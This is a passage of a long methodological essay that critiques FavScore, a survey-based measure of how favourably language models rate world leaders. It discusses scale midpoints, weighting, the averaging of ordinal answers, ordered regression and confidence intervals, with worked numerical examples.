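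Other studies suggest that models tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 language models answer a 68-question Lithuanian workplace survey while playing real employees, whose age, job and other details they were given. The median model chose an end option in 3% of its answers, compared with 27% for people, and the midpoint in 38%, compared with 21% for people. The 11 newest models used the ends slightly less than the older ones, but that difference could be due to chance. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of how well models' values match those of Europeans, reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Mistral model favour middle answers.

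Those results may not carry over to ratings of leaders, because the models were playing employees and the scales had a midpoint. If models were as cautious about leaders, giving strong answers only 3% of the time, their scores could not exceed 0.35. If they gave strong answers 27% of the time, as people did, the limit would be 0.51. A low FavScore may therefore partly reflect cautious answering, and the difference between two models may partly reflect how readily each uses "strongly".

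### What zero means

A score of zero means that favourable and unfavourable answers balance, which isn't the same as neutrality, although the paper's world maps show zero in yellow and label it "neutrality". When all 39 answers are available, the score can't be exactly zero, because each answer is worth −3, −1, +1 or +3 thirds and the sum of 39 odd numbers is always odd. The closest possible scores to zero are about −0.009 and +0.009.

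Very different sets of answers can give the same score. The table compares the imaginary leader with two others.

| | Strongly disapprove | Disapprove | Approve | Strongly approve | Score | Average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary leader | 2 | 13 | 22 | 2 | 0.077 | 0.40 |
| Only mild answers | 0 | 15 | 24 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.33 |
| Only strong answers | 18 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0.077 | 1.00 |

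The second leader gets faint praise and faint criticism. The third might be a reformer whom the model strongly praises for economic policy and strongly criticises for dishonesty, so it would be wrong to call the model neutral about this person.

The last column is the average of the answers' scores with the minus signs removed. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses the same idea to measure how extreme a person's answers are. On FavScore's scale, this average runs from 1/3, when all answers are mild, to 1, when all are strong, so it distinguishes the second leader from the third.

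Publishing the four answer counts for every leader would be even better. For 196 leaders, eight models and two languages, the table would have 3,136 rows. The paper's charts of the highest- and lowest-scoring leaders show how many answers each score is based on, but not how many of those answers chose each option.

Readers could also use the counts to apply a different coding. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes a score from −1 to +1 in which "in favor" and "rather in favor" both count as +1, a neutral answer counts as 0, and both kinds of opposition count as −1. If "approve" and "strongly approve" were merged the same way, the first two leaders in the table would score 9/39 = 0.23, three times their FavScore, while the third would stay at 0.077. A leader with 39 mild approvals would go from 0.33 to 1. Merging the options removes the effect of a model's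 tendency to avoid the strongest options, but it also gives mild approval the same score as strong approval.

A model with no leaning needn't score near zero either, since it may pick "approve" for leaders it knows nothing about. How often this happens is unknown, but models often avoid choosing a side when the options allow it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models which of two alternatives they preferred, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of those last two answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The questions weren't about politicians, but the result suggests that a forced choice can hide a good deal of indifference or uncertainty.

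Adding a midpoint would make zero a possible answer, but what zero means would still be unclear. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on human respondents in which middle categories introduced ambiguity instead of measuring neutrality. Someone who ticks the middle box may see equal good and bad, know nothing about the subject, or prefer not to say. Rozado's work scores the sentiment of a text about a public figure as −1, 0 or +1, which creates a similar problem because a dry biography and a text that mixes praise with criticism could both get 0.

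A four-option question can also give values near zero if the score is calculated from the model's probabilities instead of its final choice. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "disapprove" 0.4, the expected score is 0.6/3 − 0.4/3 = 0.07, whereas recording only the more likely answer gives 0.33. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for every option. Averaged over all respondents, these probabilities matched the spread of people's answers much better than answers rounded to a single option. But an expected score of zero could come from a model split evenly between the two mild options or between the two strong ones.

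### The weights hidden in a plain average

Because all 39 questions count equally, categories with more questions have more weight.

| Category | Questions | Share of the score | Share if categories counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 4 | 10% | 20% |
| Policy approval | 10 | 26% | 20% |
| Traits | 17 | 44% | 20% |
| Affect | 4 | 10% | 20% |
| Future outlook | 4 | 10% | 20% |

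The questions about traits such as likeability, decisiveness and honesty therefore count more than four times as much as the questions about overall approval, which come closest to what pollsters call an approval rating.

People who build country rankings know this problem well. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that equal weighting does not mean "no weights", and that groups with more variables have more influence. It calls weights "essentially value judgements".

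The choice can change which of two leaders scores higher. Suppose a model gives only mild answers about leaders A and B. The table shows how many of these answers are favourable and the mean score in each category. The questions about anger and fear have been reversed.

| Category | Questions | A: favourable | A: mean | B: favourable | B: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 4 | 0 | −0.33 | 3 | +0.17 |
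| Policy approval | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Traits | 17 | 17 | +0.33 | 8 | −0.02 |
| Affect | 4 | 0 | −0.33 | 3 | +0.17 |
| Future outlook | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

- Averaged over all 39 questions, A has 24 favourable answers and scores 0.077, while B has 21 and scores 0.026.
- Averaged over the five category means, A scores −0.067 and B scores +0.063.

A scores higher with the first method and B with the second, although the answers are the same. The example is deliberately extreme. In practice, a model that rates a leader's character favourably will usually rate their work favourably too, and the weights matter less when the ratings in different categories are closer.

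Category means have drawbacks too. They give the four affect questions a fifth of the score, so quirks in the wording of any one of them affect the result more. Failing to reverse the anger and fear questions could also distort the score by up to 0.20, rather than 0.10. Besides equal weighting, another option is to weight each question separately. Statements in the Political Compass test differ in how much they count and in which direction, but someone has to justify each weight.

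Some questions overlap, so an average can count the same judgement twice. Questions about how a leader is "handling the job as leader" and "leading the government" are nearly the same, and several trait questions ask about effectiveness in slightly different words. Still, dropping questions just because their answers are correlated would be a mistake. The OECD handbook warns against doing so mechanically even for country rankings, and the items of a Likert scale ought to correlate. A lack of correlation is a bigger worry, because if leaders often get favourable ratings for traits but unfavourable ones for policies, the two offset each other in the average and the disagreement is hidden.

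The simplest remedy is to publish the five category means next to the total, as the OECD recommends for any composite index. Readers could then see which categories raised or lowered a score and apply their own weights. This is especially useful when answers are missing. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave only 16 usable answers about Narendra Modi in English, so each counted for 1/16 of his score instead of 1/39, and each category's weight depended on how many of those 16 answers fell in it.

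### Comparing four-point and five-point surveys

The general formula puts any survey on a scale from −1 to +1, but this doesn't make the results comparable. *Percentage of possible score range* (2024), a note on rescaling questionnaires in mental health, objects that the method assumes the best and worst possible scores mean the same thing on the two scales being compared. If one survey's top answer is "strongly approve" and another's is "a lot of confidence", both become +1.

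Scales with identical end labels can still give different scores for the same answers, because the points in between take different values. Mild approval scores 0.33 on a four-point scale and 0.5 on a five-point scale. If 80% of answers are mild approval and 20% are mild disapproval, the overall score is 0.20 on the four-point scale and 0.30 on the five-point scale.

A midpoint pulls the five-point score back towards zero. Suppose a model chooses it for 38% of the questions, the typical rate in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey, and the rest of its answers are mild and split 80 to 20. The five-point score is then 0.62 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.19. What the same model would score on four points depends on what it does when the midpoint disappears:

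- If those 38% split evenly between "approve" and "disapprove", the score is 0.12.
- If they split 80 to 20 like the others, it is 0.20.
- If they all become "approve", it is 0.25.

When a scale has no midpoint, survey researchers expect people who would have chosen it to move to the mild answers on either side. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this on nine models with 126 pairs of questions. All but one of the models trained on human feedback moved towards the mild answers more than the base versions of Llama 2 did. Those models are now old. The measure also adds up the mild answers on both sides, so it doesn't show which of the three cases above is most likely.

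The order of leaders can safely be compared between surveys, even when the surveys offer different numbers of options. If one survey puts Støre above Orbán and another puts Orbán above Støre, they disagree. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) takes this approach with three Spanish party leaders. A model played left-wing and right-wing readers, and the researchers measured how its reactions to a post changed with the leader named as the post's author. Polls had asked Spaniards to rate the same leaders from 1 to 10. Because the two measures have different scales, the researchers compared only the order of the leaders within each political group and the sign of each difference.

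To compare the sizes of scores across the two formats, researchers need the same model to answer the same questions in both. This shows how scores on one scale correspond to scores on the other, at least for that model and those leaders. Using the same format from the start is easier. To compare a model with a human poll, researchers can take a four-option question the pollster already asks and score only the model's repeated answers to it.

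## Treating ordered answers as evenly spaced numbers

The rescaling formula puts the four answers at −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1, so each step up the list is worth 2/3. Moving from "disapprove" to "approve" therefore counts as much as moving from "approve" to "strongly approve". This may well be wrong, because the first step turns a negative verdict into a positive one, while the second only adds emphasis.

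The answers are ordinal data, which means that their labels give only an order. "Strongly approve" is more favourable than "approve", but we don't know by how much. Averages make sense for interval data, where equal numerical differences represent equal amounts. Piedrahita and colleagues write that they treat the answers as interval data "to justify averaging" and to calculate confidence intervals. This reasoning is backwards, because wanting to average the answers is not evidence that the steps between them are equal. They are more careful with the F-scale, where they compare English and Mandarin answers with a sign test because, they say, it suits ordinal data.

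### A tie that depends on the spacing

Suppose a model answers four questions about each of two leaders. Leader A gets four times "approve". Leader B gets "strongly approve" twice and "disapprove" twice. If the strong answers are worth ±1 and the mild ones ±*m*, then

- A scores *m*,
- B scores (2 − 2*m*)/4 = (1 − *m*)/2.

| Value of a mild answer | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
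| ±1/3 (FavScore) | 0.33 | 0.33 | tie |
| ±0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |

Nothing in the eight answers tells us which row is right.

For other pairs of leaders, no spacing can change the order. To find out, take each leader's share of answers at or below "strongly disapprove", at or below "disapprove", and at or below "approve". Call these shares A₁, A₂ and A₃ for leader A, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ for leader B. If the three steps between the answers have sizes *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, then

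A's average − B's average = *d*₁(B₁ − A₁) + *d*₂(B₂ − A₂) + *d*₃(B₃ − A₃).

Because the steps are always positive, A can't fall behind B if none of the three brackets is negative, whatever numbers we give the answers. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If one bracket is positive and another negative, some spacing will reverse the order. In the example, the brackets are 0, +0.5 and −0.5, so A leads whenever the step from "disapprove" to "approve" is larger than the step from "approve" to "strongly approve".

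The equation also shows how uneven the steps must be for a reversal. With brackets of 0, +0.20 and −0.02, the top step would have to be more than ten times as large as the middle one, so few people would worry about one occurring.

The same reasoning applies to groups of leaders. GPT-4o's English scores were on average 0.15 higher for democratic leaders than for authoritarian ones. Let *S* be the democratic leaders' advantage in net strong approval (the share of "strongly approve" minus the share of "strongly disapprove") and *M* their advantage in net mild approval. The gap in scores is then *S* + *mM*. Since it equals 0.15 at *m* = 1/3, it stays positive for every *m* between 0 and 1 as long as *S* is between 0 and about 0.23. A value above 0.23 is unlikely if models rarely give strong answers. A value below zero is conceivable, because authoritarian leaders might get some strong approval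 on questions about toughness, but they probably get more strong disapproval on other questions. Democratic leaders would therefore probably still score higher under other spacings, but the paper doesn't include the answer counts needed to confirm this.

### From Stevens to the defenders of averages

The rule against averaging ordinal data goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a human sensation such as loudness, and had failed to agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by sorting scales into four types:

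- On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like those on football shirts.
- On an ordinal scale, they give an order, as with the hardness of minerals.
- On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius.
- On a ratio scale, zero also means "none", as with length.

In his scheme, a statistic is appropriate for a scale if it still holds under every renumbering the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order. Such a renumbering does not change which answer is the median, but it can reverse the order of two means, as it did for leaders A and B.

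Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "in the strictest propriety" researchers should not take means of such data, but that doing so often "leads to fruitful results" and a ban would probably serve no good purpose. He warned that these means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, and advised caution about conclusions drawn from them.

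The argument resumed in medical education, where researchers use Likert items constantly. Jamieson (2004) objected to treating the answers as evenly spaced numbers, and added that even if the steps are equal, answers often cluster at one end or form two separate groups, which makes the usual tests less suitable. Carifio and Perla, in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, replied that the alternatives Jamieson recommended are less sensitive and less powerful, so they miss more real differences.

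Geoff Norman, a leading researcher in the same field, concluded from real and simulated data that the usual tests, which are based on averages, work with Likert answers and are generally more robust than tests based on ranks. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* calls his evidence compelling. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* reports that, in a survey with a four-point scale, both kinds of test led to the same conclusions in practically all cases, perhaps because the groups were large and their answers had similar distributions.

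### Equal averages, different attitudes

I think much of this dispute is about two different questions. Norman's evidence is about how often a test wrongly reports a difference between two groups with the same true average score. Stevens worried about whether a higher average score indicates more of the thing we want to measure. A test can be reliable about the scores and still mislead us about the attitude behind them. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* also separates these two questions.

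In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles mentioning "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as evenly spaced. The paper shows that this can cause three kinds of error: false alarms (finding a difference where none exists), misses (failing to find a real difference), and inversions (getting the averages in the wrong order).

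All three occur in a small example. Suppose each answer depends on a hidden degree of favourability that follows a bell curve across questions. A value below −1 becomes "strongly disapprove", −1 to 0 becomes "disapprove", 0 to 1 becomes "approve", and above 1 becomes "strongly approve".

| Leader | Hidden average | Hidden spread (standard deviation) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
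| D | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| F | 1.07 | 2.0 | 0.38 |

C and D have the same hidden average, but C scores much higher, which is a false alarm. C and F get the same score although F's hidden average is far higher, which is a miss. E has a higher hidden average than C but a lower score, which is an inversion.

The distortion in this example comes from the limits of the scale, not from uneven steps, because the cut-off points are evenly spaced. A judgement can't count for more than +1, however favourable it is, and leaders who attract extreme judgements in both directions lose more at the end nearer their average. A controversial reformer could therefore score lower than a bland administrator whom the model judges less favourably on average.

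### Does averaging 39 questions help?

Defenders of averaging often accept that a single item is ordinal but say that a scale made of many items is different.

One argument is that the average of 39 answers can take many values, and its distribution is usually much closer to a bell curve than that of a single answer, which makes standard tests and error bars more accurate. I see little reason to doubt this.

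Liddell and Kruschke dispute the other claim, that the average of many items comes closer to an interval measurement of the attitude. They report that averaging several ordinal items does not solve the problem or even reduce it. In the example above, more questions would bring leader D's average closer to the misleading value of 0.22. FavScore uses the same labels and numbers for all its approval questions, so an error in the spacing affects them all alike.

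Using questions that vary in how easy they are to agree with can partly reduce this problem. For example, "can get things done" is probably easier to agree with than "is a person to admire". If the questions vary enough, then at every level of favourability a small change will alter the answer to some question, and the total will reflect differences more evenly. Whether the 39 questions vary enough is unknown.

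The second claim also requires that the items measure one thing. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* recommends checking this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items agree, or with factor analysis, which looks for separate groups of items. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, the simplest version of alpha is

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 39 items, an average correlation of only 0.2 between items gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent. Alpha is therefore a weak test for a questionnaire this long, and factor analysis would be more informative. The FavScore paper reports neither alpha nor a factor analysis.

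### The strongest version of the objection comes from happiness research

In happiness surveys, people say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and economists compare the averages of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that these answers alone almost never show which group is happier on average.

One analysis treats happiness as a hidden quantity cut into three categories, and estimates its distribution in each of two groups. In large samples the groups will almost always have somewhat different spreads, and the one with the wider spread has more people at both extremes. If we stretch the top of the hidden scale far enough, that group comes out happier on average, and if we stretch the bottom far enough, less happy. Both versions of the scale keep every person in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers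 which is correct.

In a 2018 working paper, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None could be obtained without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

This goes further than the reversal between leaders A and B. In that example we changed only the numbers attached to the four labels, and comparing three cumulative shares was enough to rule out a reversal. Bond and Lang also allow for differences within a label, because two people who both say "very happy" may have very different levels of happiness.

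Bond and Lang's version of the problem applies in full to a chatbot if we read its FavScore as a measure of its underlying attitude. If the score only summarises which options the model picked, "strongly approve" doesn't stand for a hidden attitude, and the three shares are enough to describe the answers.

The Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, discusses their argument in a report on whether subjective scales are comparable. An obvious reply is that a reversal may be possible but implausible. I find this fairly convincing when the scale would have to be stretched to an extreme degree, but someone has to work out how extreme the stretching is in each case.

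### Shares and ranks

The simplest alternative is to report what share of the answers went to each option. All of leader A's answers were mild approval, while half of leader B's were strong approval and the other half were not approval at all. Readers can see from these shares why it is unclear which leader ranks higher. Merging the mild and strong answers gives a single approval percentage that doesn't depend on the spacing between options.

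A median also avoids the spacing problem, but with 39 usable answers it is always one of the four labels, so most leaders would probably tie with many others.

*Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) defines rank tests as tests that depend only on the ranks of the observations, which here means the order of the answers. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, compares every answer about one leader with every answer about the other and counts how often each leader has the higher answer. A and B each have the higher answer in 8 of the 16 comparisons.

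These tests are fine for comparing two leaders, but they may not produce a ranking. Take three more leaders with ten answers each:

- X gets ten times "approve".
- Y gets six times "disapprove" and four times "strongly approve".
- Z gets four times "strongly disapprove" and six times "strongly approve".

X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and loses in 40%. Y beats Z in 40%, loses in 36% and ties in the rest. But Z beats X in 60%, so no ranking is consistent with all three results.

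Because a model answers the same 39 questions about every leader, it makes more sense to compare the answers question by question, as the sign test does. Suppose one leader gets the better answer on 14 questions, the other on 5, and they tie on 20. The test drops the ties and calculates how often 19 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 5. This happens 6.4% of the time, so the difference just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The result would be the same under any spacing of the answers, even one that differed between questions. However, a jump from "strongly disapprove" to "strongly approve" counts the same as a single step, and the calculation assumes the questions are independent, which overlapping questions are not.

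### Ordered regression

Ordered regression estimates the cut-off points from the data instead of fixing the distances between answers in advance. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) offer a tutorial with free software, and Liddell and Kruschke recommend a version of the method.

1. Give each leader an unknown position *η* on a hidden scale.
2. Place three unknown thresholds, *θ*₁ < *θ*₂ < *θ*₃, on the same scale. They separate the four answers and are the same for all leaders.
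3. Assume a shape for the random variation around each leader's position. A normal curve gives an ordered probit, and a logistic curve, which looks similar but has slightly heavier tails, gives an ordered logit.
4. Calculate the probability of each answer. In an ordered logit, the probability of an answer at or below option *k* is 1 / (1 + e^(*η* − *θ*ₖ)).
5. Let the software find the positions and thresholds that fit the recorded answers best.

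Suppose the thresholds are −2, 0 and 3, so that "approve" covers a wider range than "disapprove". The model's answers about two leaders would then have these probabilities:

| Position | Strongly disapprove | Disapprove | Approve | Strongly approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 30% | 55% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 15% | 64% | 18% |

Moving up one unit multiplies the odds of an answer above any given threshold by e, about 2.7. The FavScore study asked more than 7,600 questions per model and language, which should be plenty to estimate the thresholds unless a model refuses very often or hardly ever uses the strong options.

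The method replaces the assumption of equal steps with the assumptions that the hidden variation has a particular shape and, in the method's basic form, the same spread for every leader. The example of leaders C to F shows why the spread matters, and more flexible versions can estimate it separately for each leader. Bond and Lang's objection still applies to these versions, since assuming a different shape can reverse the order of the leaders. When a chatbot answers at a temperature of zero, nearly all the variation comes from differences between the questions, so most of the variation that the regression treats as random is not random.

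### An ordered logit on 398 leaders

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, used an ordered logit to test whether models favour leaders from their own country. The data are models' replies to a user's stated plans, not survey answers. Peterson gave six models five supportive and five hostile plans for each of 398 politicians, such as "I've decided to go all out as a propagandist for" a named leader, for a total of 23,880 prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the six models, coded each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1), and a person reviewed the unclear cases. Peterson reversed the sign for hostile plans when calculating a leader's score.

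With three categories, the regression needed only two thresholds. It also included an adjustment for each model, an approximate adjustment for each country, and a yes/no variable for whether the leader and model came from the same country. The same-country coefficient was 0.048 (standard error 0.049), which corresponds to about 5% higher odds of a more favourable category, with a 95% range from about 5% lower to 15% higher. Peterson found no evidence of home bias, but warned that there were few same-country cases and that the country adjustments might have absorbed some of the effect.

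Peterson lists two values for the thresholds, −0.698 and 0.313, but doesn't explain how to read them. In a common Python package, the second number is the logarithm of the distance between the thresholds, which would put them at −0.70 and 0.67. This reading is probably right, because under it the regression predicts that about 33% of replies are neutral, which matches Peterson's separate count. "Neutral" then sits almost exactly in the middle, so a plain average of −1, 0 and +1 would likely have led to the same conclusion.

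The shared thresholds are harder to defend. Claude 3 Sonnet was neutral in 70% of its replies about leaders, and GPT-3.5-turbo in only 9%. The adjustment for each model can shift all its replies up or down, but it can't widen the neutral range for Claude alone.

Peterson avoided this problem in another experiment, on news sources, by running a separate regression for each model. That experiment also allows a comparison between ordered logit and ordinary regression, which treats the three categories as evenly spaced. A source's left–right position had a significant effect in the same three models under both methods. The choice of method made little difference overall, but it did change one result for GPT-3.5-turbo, where the effect of a source's trustworthiness was significant in the ordered logit but not in the ordinary regression.

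### Trying several spacings

Anyone who prefers plain averages can keep them and check how much the spacing matters. If the strong answers stay at ±1 and the mild ones are worth ±*m*, a leader's score is

(strong approvals − strong disapprovals + *m* × (mild approvals − mild disapprovals)) / number of answers.

The imaginary leader with 2, 13, 22 and 2 answers scores 0.046 at *m* = 0.2, 0.077 at *m* = 1/3 and 0.138 at *m* = 0.6. The leader with 18 strong disapprovals and 21 strong approvals scores 0.077 at all three values, and so ranks above the imaginary leader at *m* = 0.2, ties at *m* = 1/3 and ranks below at *m* = 0.6.

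The gap between two groups changes linearly with *m*, so researchers can check which group is ahead by calculating the gap at just two values. Setting *m* to 0 counts only the strong answers, and setting it to 1 treats mild and strong answers alike. If democratic leaders are ahead at both values, they are ahead at every value in between. To cover uneven and lopsided spacings as well, researchers can compare the three cumulative shares. Neither check requires new requests to a model.

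### Does a model use the labels consistently?

Human respondents differ in what they mean by "strongly". Bond and Lang tested whether different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way, and consistently found that they do not. A FavScore avoids one form of this problem, since a single model rates all the leaders. If that model sets a high bar for "strongly approve", it may apply the same bar to every leader.

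A label such as "approve" may not mean the same thing for every leader. A model might choose strong answers only for leaders it knows in detail. Famous leaders would then get scores further from zero than obscure ones, even when the model's written assessments of them are equally warm. Researchers can check this by asking for a rating from 0 to 100 along with the label. If the average rating for "approve" is about 65 for both famous and obscure leaders, the label is stable across levels of fame. The same ratings would give a rough idea of the distances between labels, though models' numerical ratings also depend on the scale.

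Comparisons between languages are riskier because the labels change. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated authoritarian leaders 0.20 higher in Mandarin than in English and democratic leaders 0.21 higher. These increases could mean that the model rates leaders of both kinds more favourably in Mandarin, or that the Mandarin for "approve" is a slightly weaker expression, which the model picks more readily.

A general shift like this can also distort the gap between groups. Ministral-8B's averages in English were −0.21 for authoritarian leaders and −0.02 for democratic ones, a gap of 0.19. In Mandarin they were 0.28 and 0.31, a gap of only 0.04. If the model used only the two mild answers, its share of "approve" rose from 19% to 91% for authoritarian leaders and from 47% to 97% for democratic ones. With both shares so close to 100%, the groups had little room to differ.

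An ordered logit measures the gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of approval), which have no upper limit. On that scale, the gap falls only from 1.33 to 1.15, a decline of about 13%, compared with 80% by the other measure for the same answers. Ministral may also have used some strong answers, which would change these figures, but the figures still show that we can learn little from a narrower gap near the top of the range.

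Survey researchers deal with differences in how people use the labels by adding anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates. For FavScore, these could be ten invented leaders with fixed records, described identically in English and Mandarin. If a model rates the same invented leader higher in Mandarin, the difference comes from the labels or the language, because the model can't have learned about that leader from Mandarin news. Asking eight models all 39 questions about each of the ten leaders in both languages would take 6,240 requests, about 5% of the number sent in the original study.

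## Confidence intervals from a few dozen answers

The imaginary leader's score of 0.077 is slightly favourable, but it rests on only 39 answers. If five of them had been one option lower, the score would have been negative. Piedrahita and colleagues show this kind of uncertainty with error bars, but only for the leaders with the most extreme scores. Many studies of language models have no error bars. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), of which only 16% reported any statistics.

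The error bars in the FavScore charts are 95% confidence intervals. The coverage of a method for calculating such intervals is the share of its intervals that contain the true value over many repeated samples. The method is sound if its coverage is 95%.

### The normal-approximation interval

For *n* answers with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and mean *s̄*, the usual calculation has three steps:

1. standard deviation = √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² / (*n* − 1))
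2. standard error = standard deviation / √*n*
3. interval = *s̄* ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error estimates how far the mean typically lies from the true value. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Using that curve is justified by the central limit theorem, which states that the average of independent values follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows, even if the values themselves don't.

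For the imaginary leader, the squared differences from the mean add up to 7.66. Dividing by 38 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.449. The standard error is 0.449/√39 = 0.072, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.22. It includes zero, so we can't tell from these answers whether the leader's true score is favourable or unfavourable.

Because of the square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions. An interval of ±0.05 would take about 310.

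Refusals leave some leaders with far fewer answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 26 usable answers per leader in English, and Grok 3 Beta gave about 12 in Mandarin. The table shows the intervals for the same standard deviation of 0.449.

| Usable answers | Standard error | Normal approximation | Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.072 | ±0.14 | ±0.15 |
| 26 | 0.088 | ±0.17 | ±0.18 |
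| 12 | 0.130 | ±0.25 | ±0.29 |

The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and a poor one when there are few answers. Student's *t* allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger factor, 2.02 for 39 answers and 2.20 for 12. Using it takes no extra work, so there is little reason to prefer 1.96 here. With 12 answers, even a leader who scores 0.25 might have a true score below zero.

### What would a second sample be?

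A pollster's margin of error reflects how much the result could have varied if the pollster had called different voters. It's much less clear what a FavScore interval reflects. The researchers asked the same 39 questions about every leader, once each, at a temperature of zero, and drew nothing at random. If a model were perfectly repeatable, asking again would produce the same 39 answers, so the correct interval for its score on these questions would have zero width.

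Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, interprets such intervals by treating the questions as a random sample from an infinite pool of similar questions, which Miller calls a super-population. The interval then describes the average over the whole pool. For FavScore, that would be a leader's score if the researchers could ask every reasonable opinion question about leaders.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the American standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) say researchers should specify whether they mean average performance on the fixed list of questions ("benchmark accuracy") or on the wider pool ("generalized accuracy"). The usual formula gives valid intervals for the pool, but intervals that are too wide for the fixed list.

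The FavScore intervals therefore make sense only in relation to a pool of possible questions, and that pool is vague. The researchers chose the 39 questions deliberately, so the pool has to consist of questions they might equally well have chosen. If it were just the 300 or so that they reviewed, and they had drawn the 39 at random, the interval would shrink by about 7%, because the sample would include 13% of the pool and only the rest would be unknown. There is no good reason to trust the interval for a broader pool that includes questions about civil rights, since the researchers excluded such questions on purpose.

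### Question variance and answer variance

Miller splits the score on each question into two parts, *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ. Here *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would get on question *i* over many attempts, and *ε*ᵢ is the chance deviation in one attempt. If a researcher asks *n* questions *K* times each and averages the replies to each question, then

variance of the mean = (question variance + answer variance / *K*) / *n*.

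Question variance is how much *x* differs between questions. Answer variance is how much the replies to the same question differ, averaged over the questions. Repeating questions reduces only the answer variance, while adding questions reduces both.

Two sets of results with the same average can differ in how much of their variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each problem but did much better on some than on others. On problems about logical fallacies, scores varied less between problems and the models were less consistent on each one, so repeating each problem would reduce the uncertainty more for this set.

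One of Miller's examples applies to FavScore after a change of scale. Suppose a model uses only the two mild answers, and its probability of choosing "approve" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The question variance is then 1/27 and the answer variance is 2/27. With 39 questions and one reply to each, the interval is ±0.10. Two replies per question reduce it to ±0.09 and six reduce it to ±0.07, but more replies cannot bring it below ±0.06.

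Setting the temperature to zero removes answer variance without repeating the questions, but Miller advises against it ("Don't touch the thermostat!"). In the example, the model would always give its likelier answer, "approve" on half of the questions and "disapprove" on the other half. The question variance would rise from 1/27 to 3/27, because each question's score would move from somewhere between −1/3 and +1/3 to one of those two values. The total variance would be the same as for a single reply per question at the normal temperature, so the interval would still be ±0.10, but repeating the questions could no longer narrow it.

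A low temperature can also shift the score. Suppose the probability of "approve" is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, the model approves two-thirds of the time, and its expected score is 0.11. At temperature zero, it approves on the three-quarters of questions where that probability exceeds one half, and the score rises to 0.17.

Miller makes an exception for researchers who want to study a model at the lower temperature. That's a weak defence for FavScore, because its results are supposed to reflect the answers people get, and people mostly use chatbots at higher temperatures. Saving money is a better reason, since a single reply at temperature zero is as precise as one at the normal temperature, at least in this example.

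Answers still varied somewhat at temperature zero. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.40 points across the three runs of the F-scale and calls them small. Whether they are small depends on whether they describe the overall averages or single answers, which the paper doesn't specify. If 0.40 is the spread of the three overall averages, it corresponds to 0.16 on FavScore's scale, which is larger than the standard error from the choice of questions. If it is the typical spread of a single answer, the average of 30 answers would vary by only about 0.03 on that scale.

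Anyone who repeats the questions should average the replies to each question, then apply the formula to the 39 averages. Pooling all the replies makes the interval too narrow. If a model gave the same 39 answers about the imaginary leader in each of ten runs, applying the formula to all 390 replies would give an interval of ±0.04 instead of ±0.14, even though the nine extra runs added no information about how the model answers other questions.

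### Twelve identical answers

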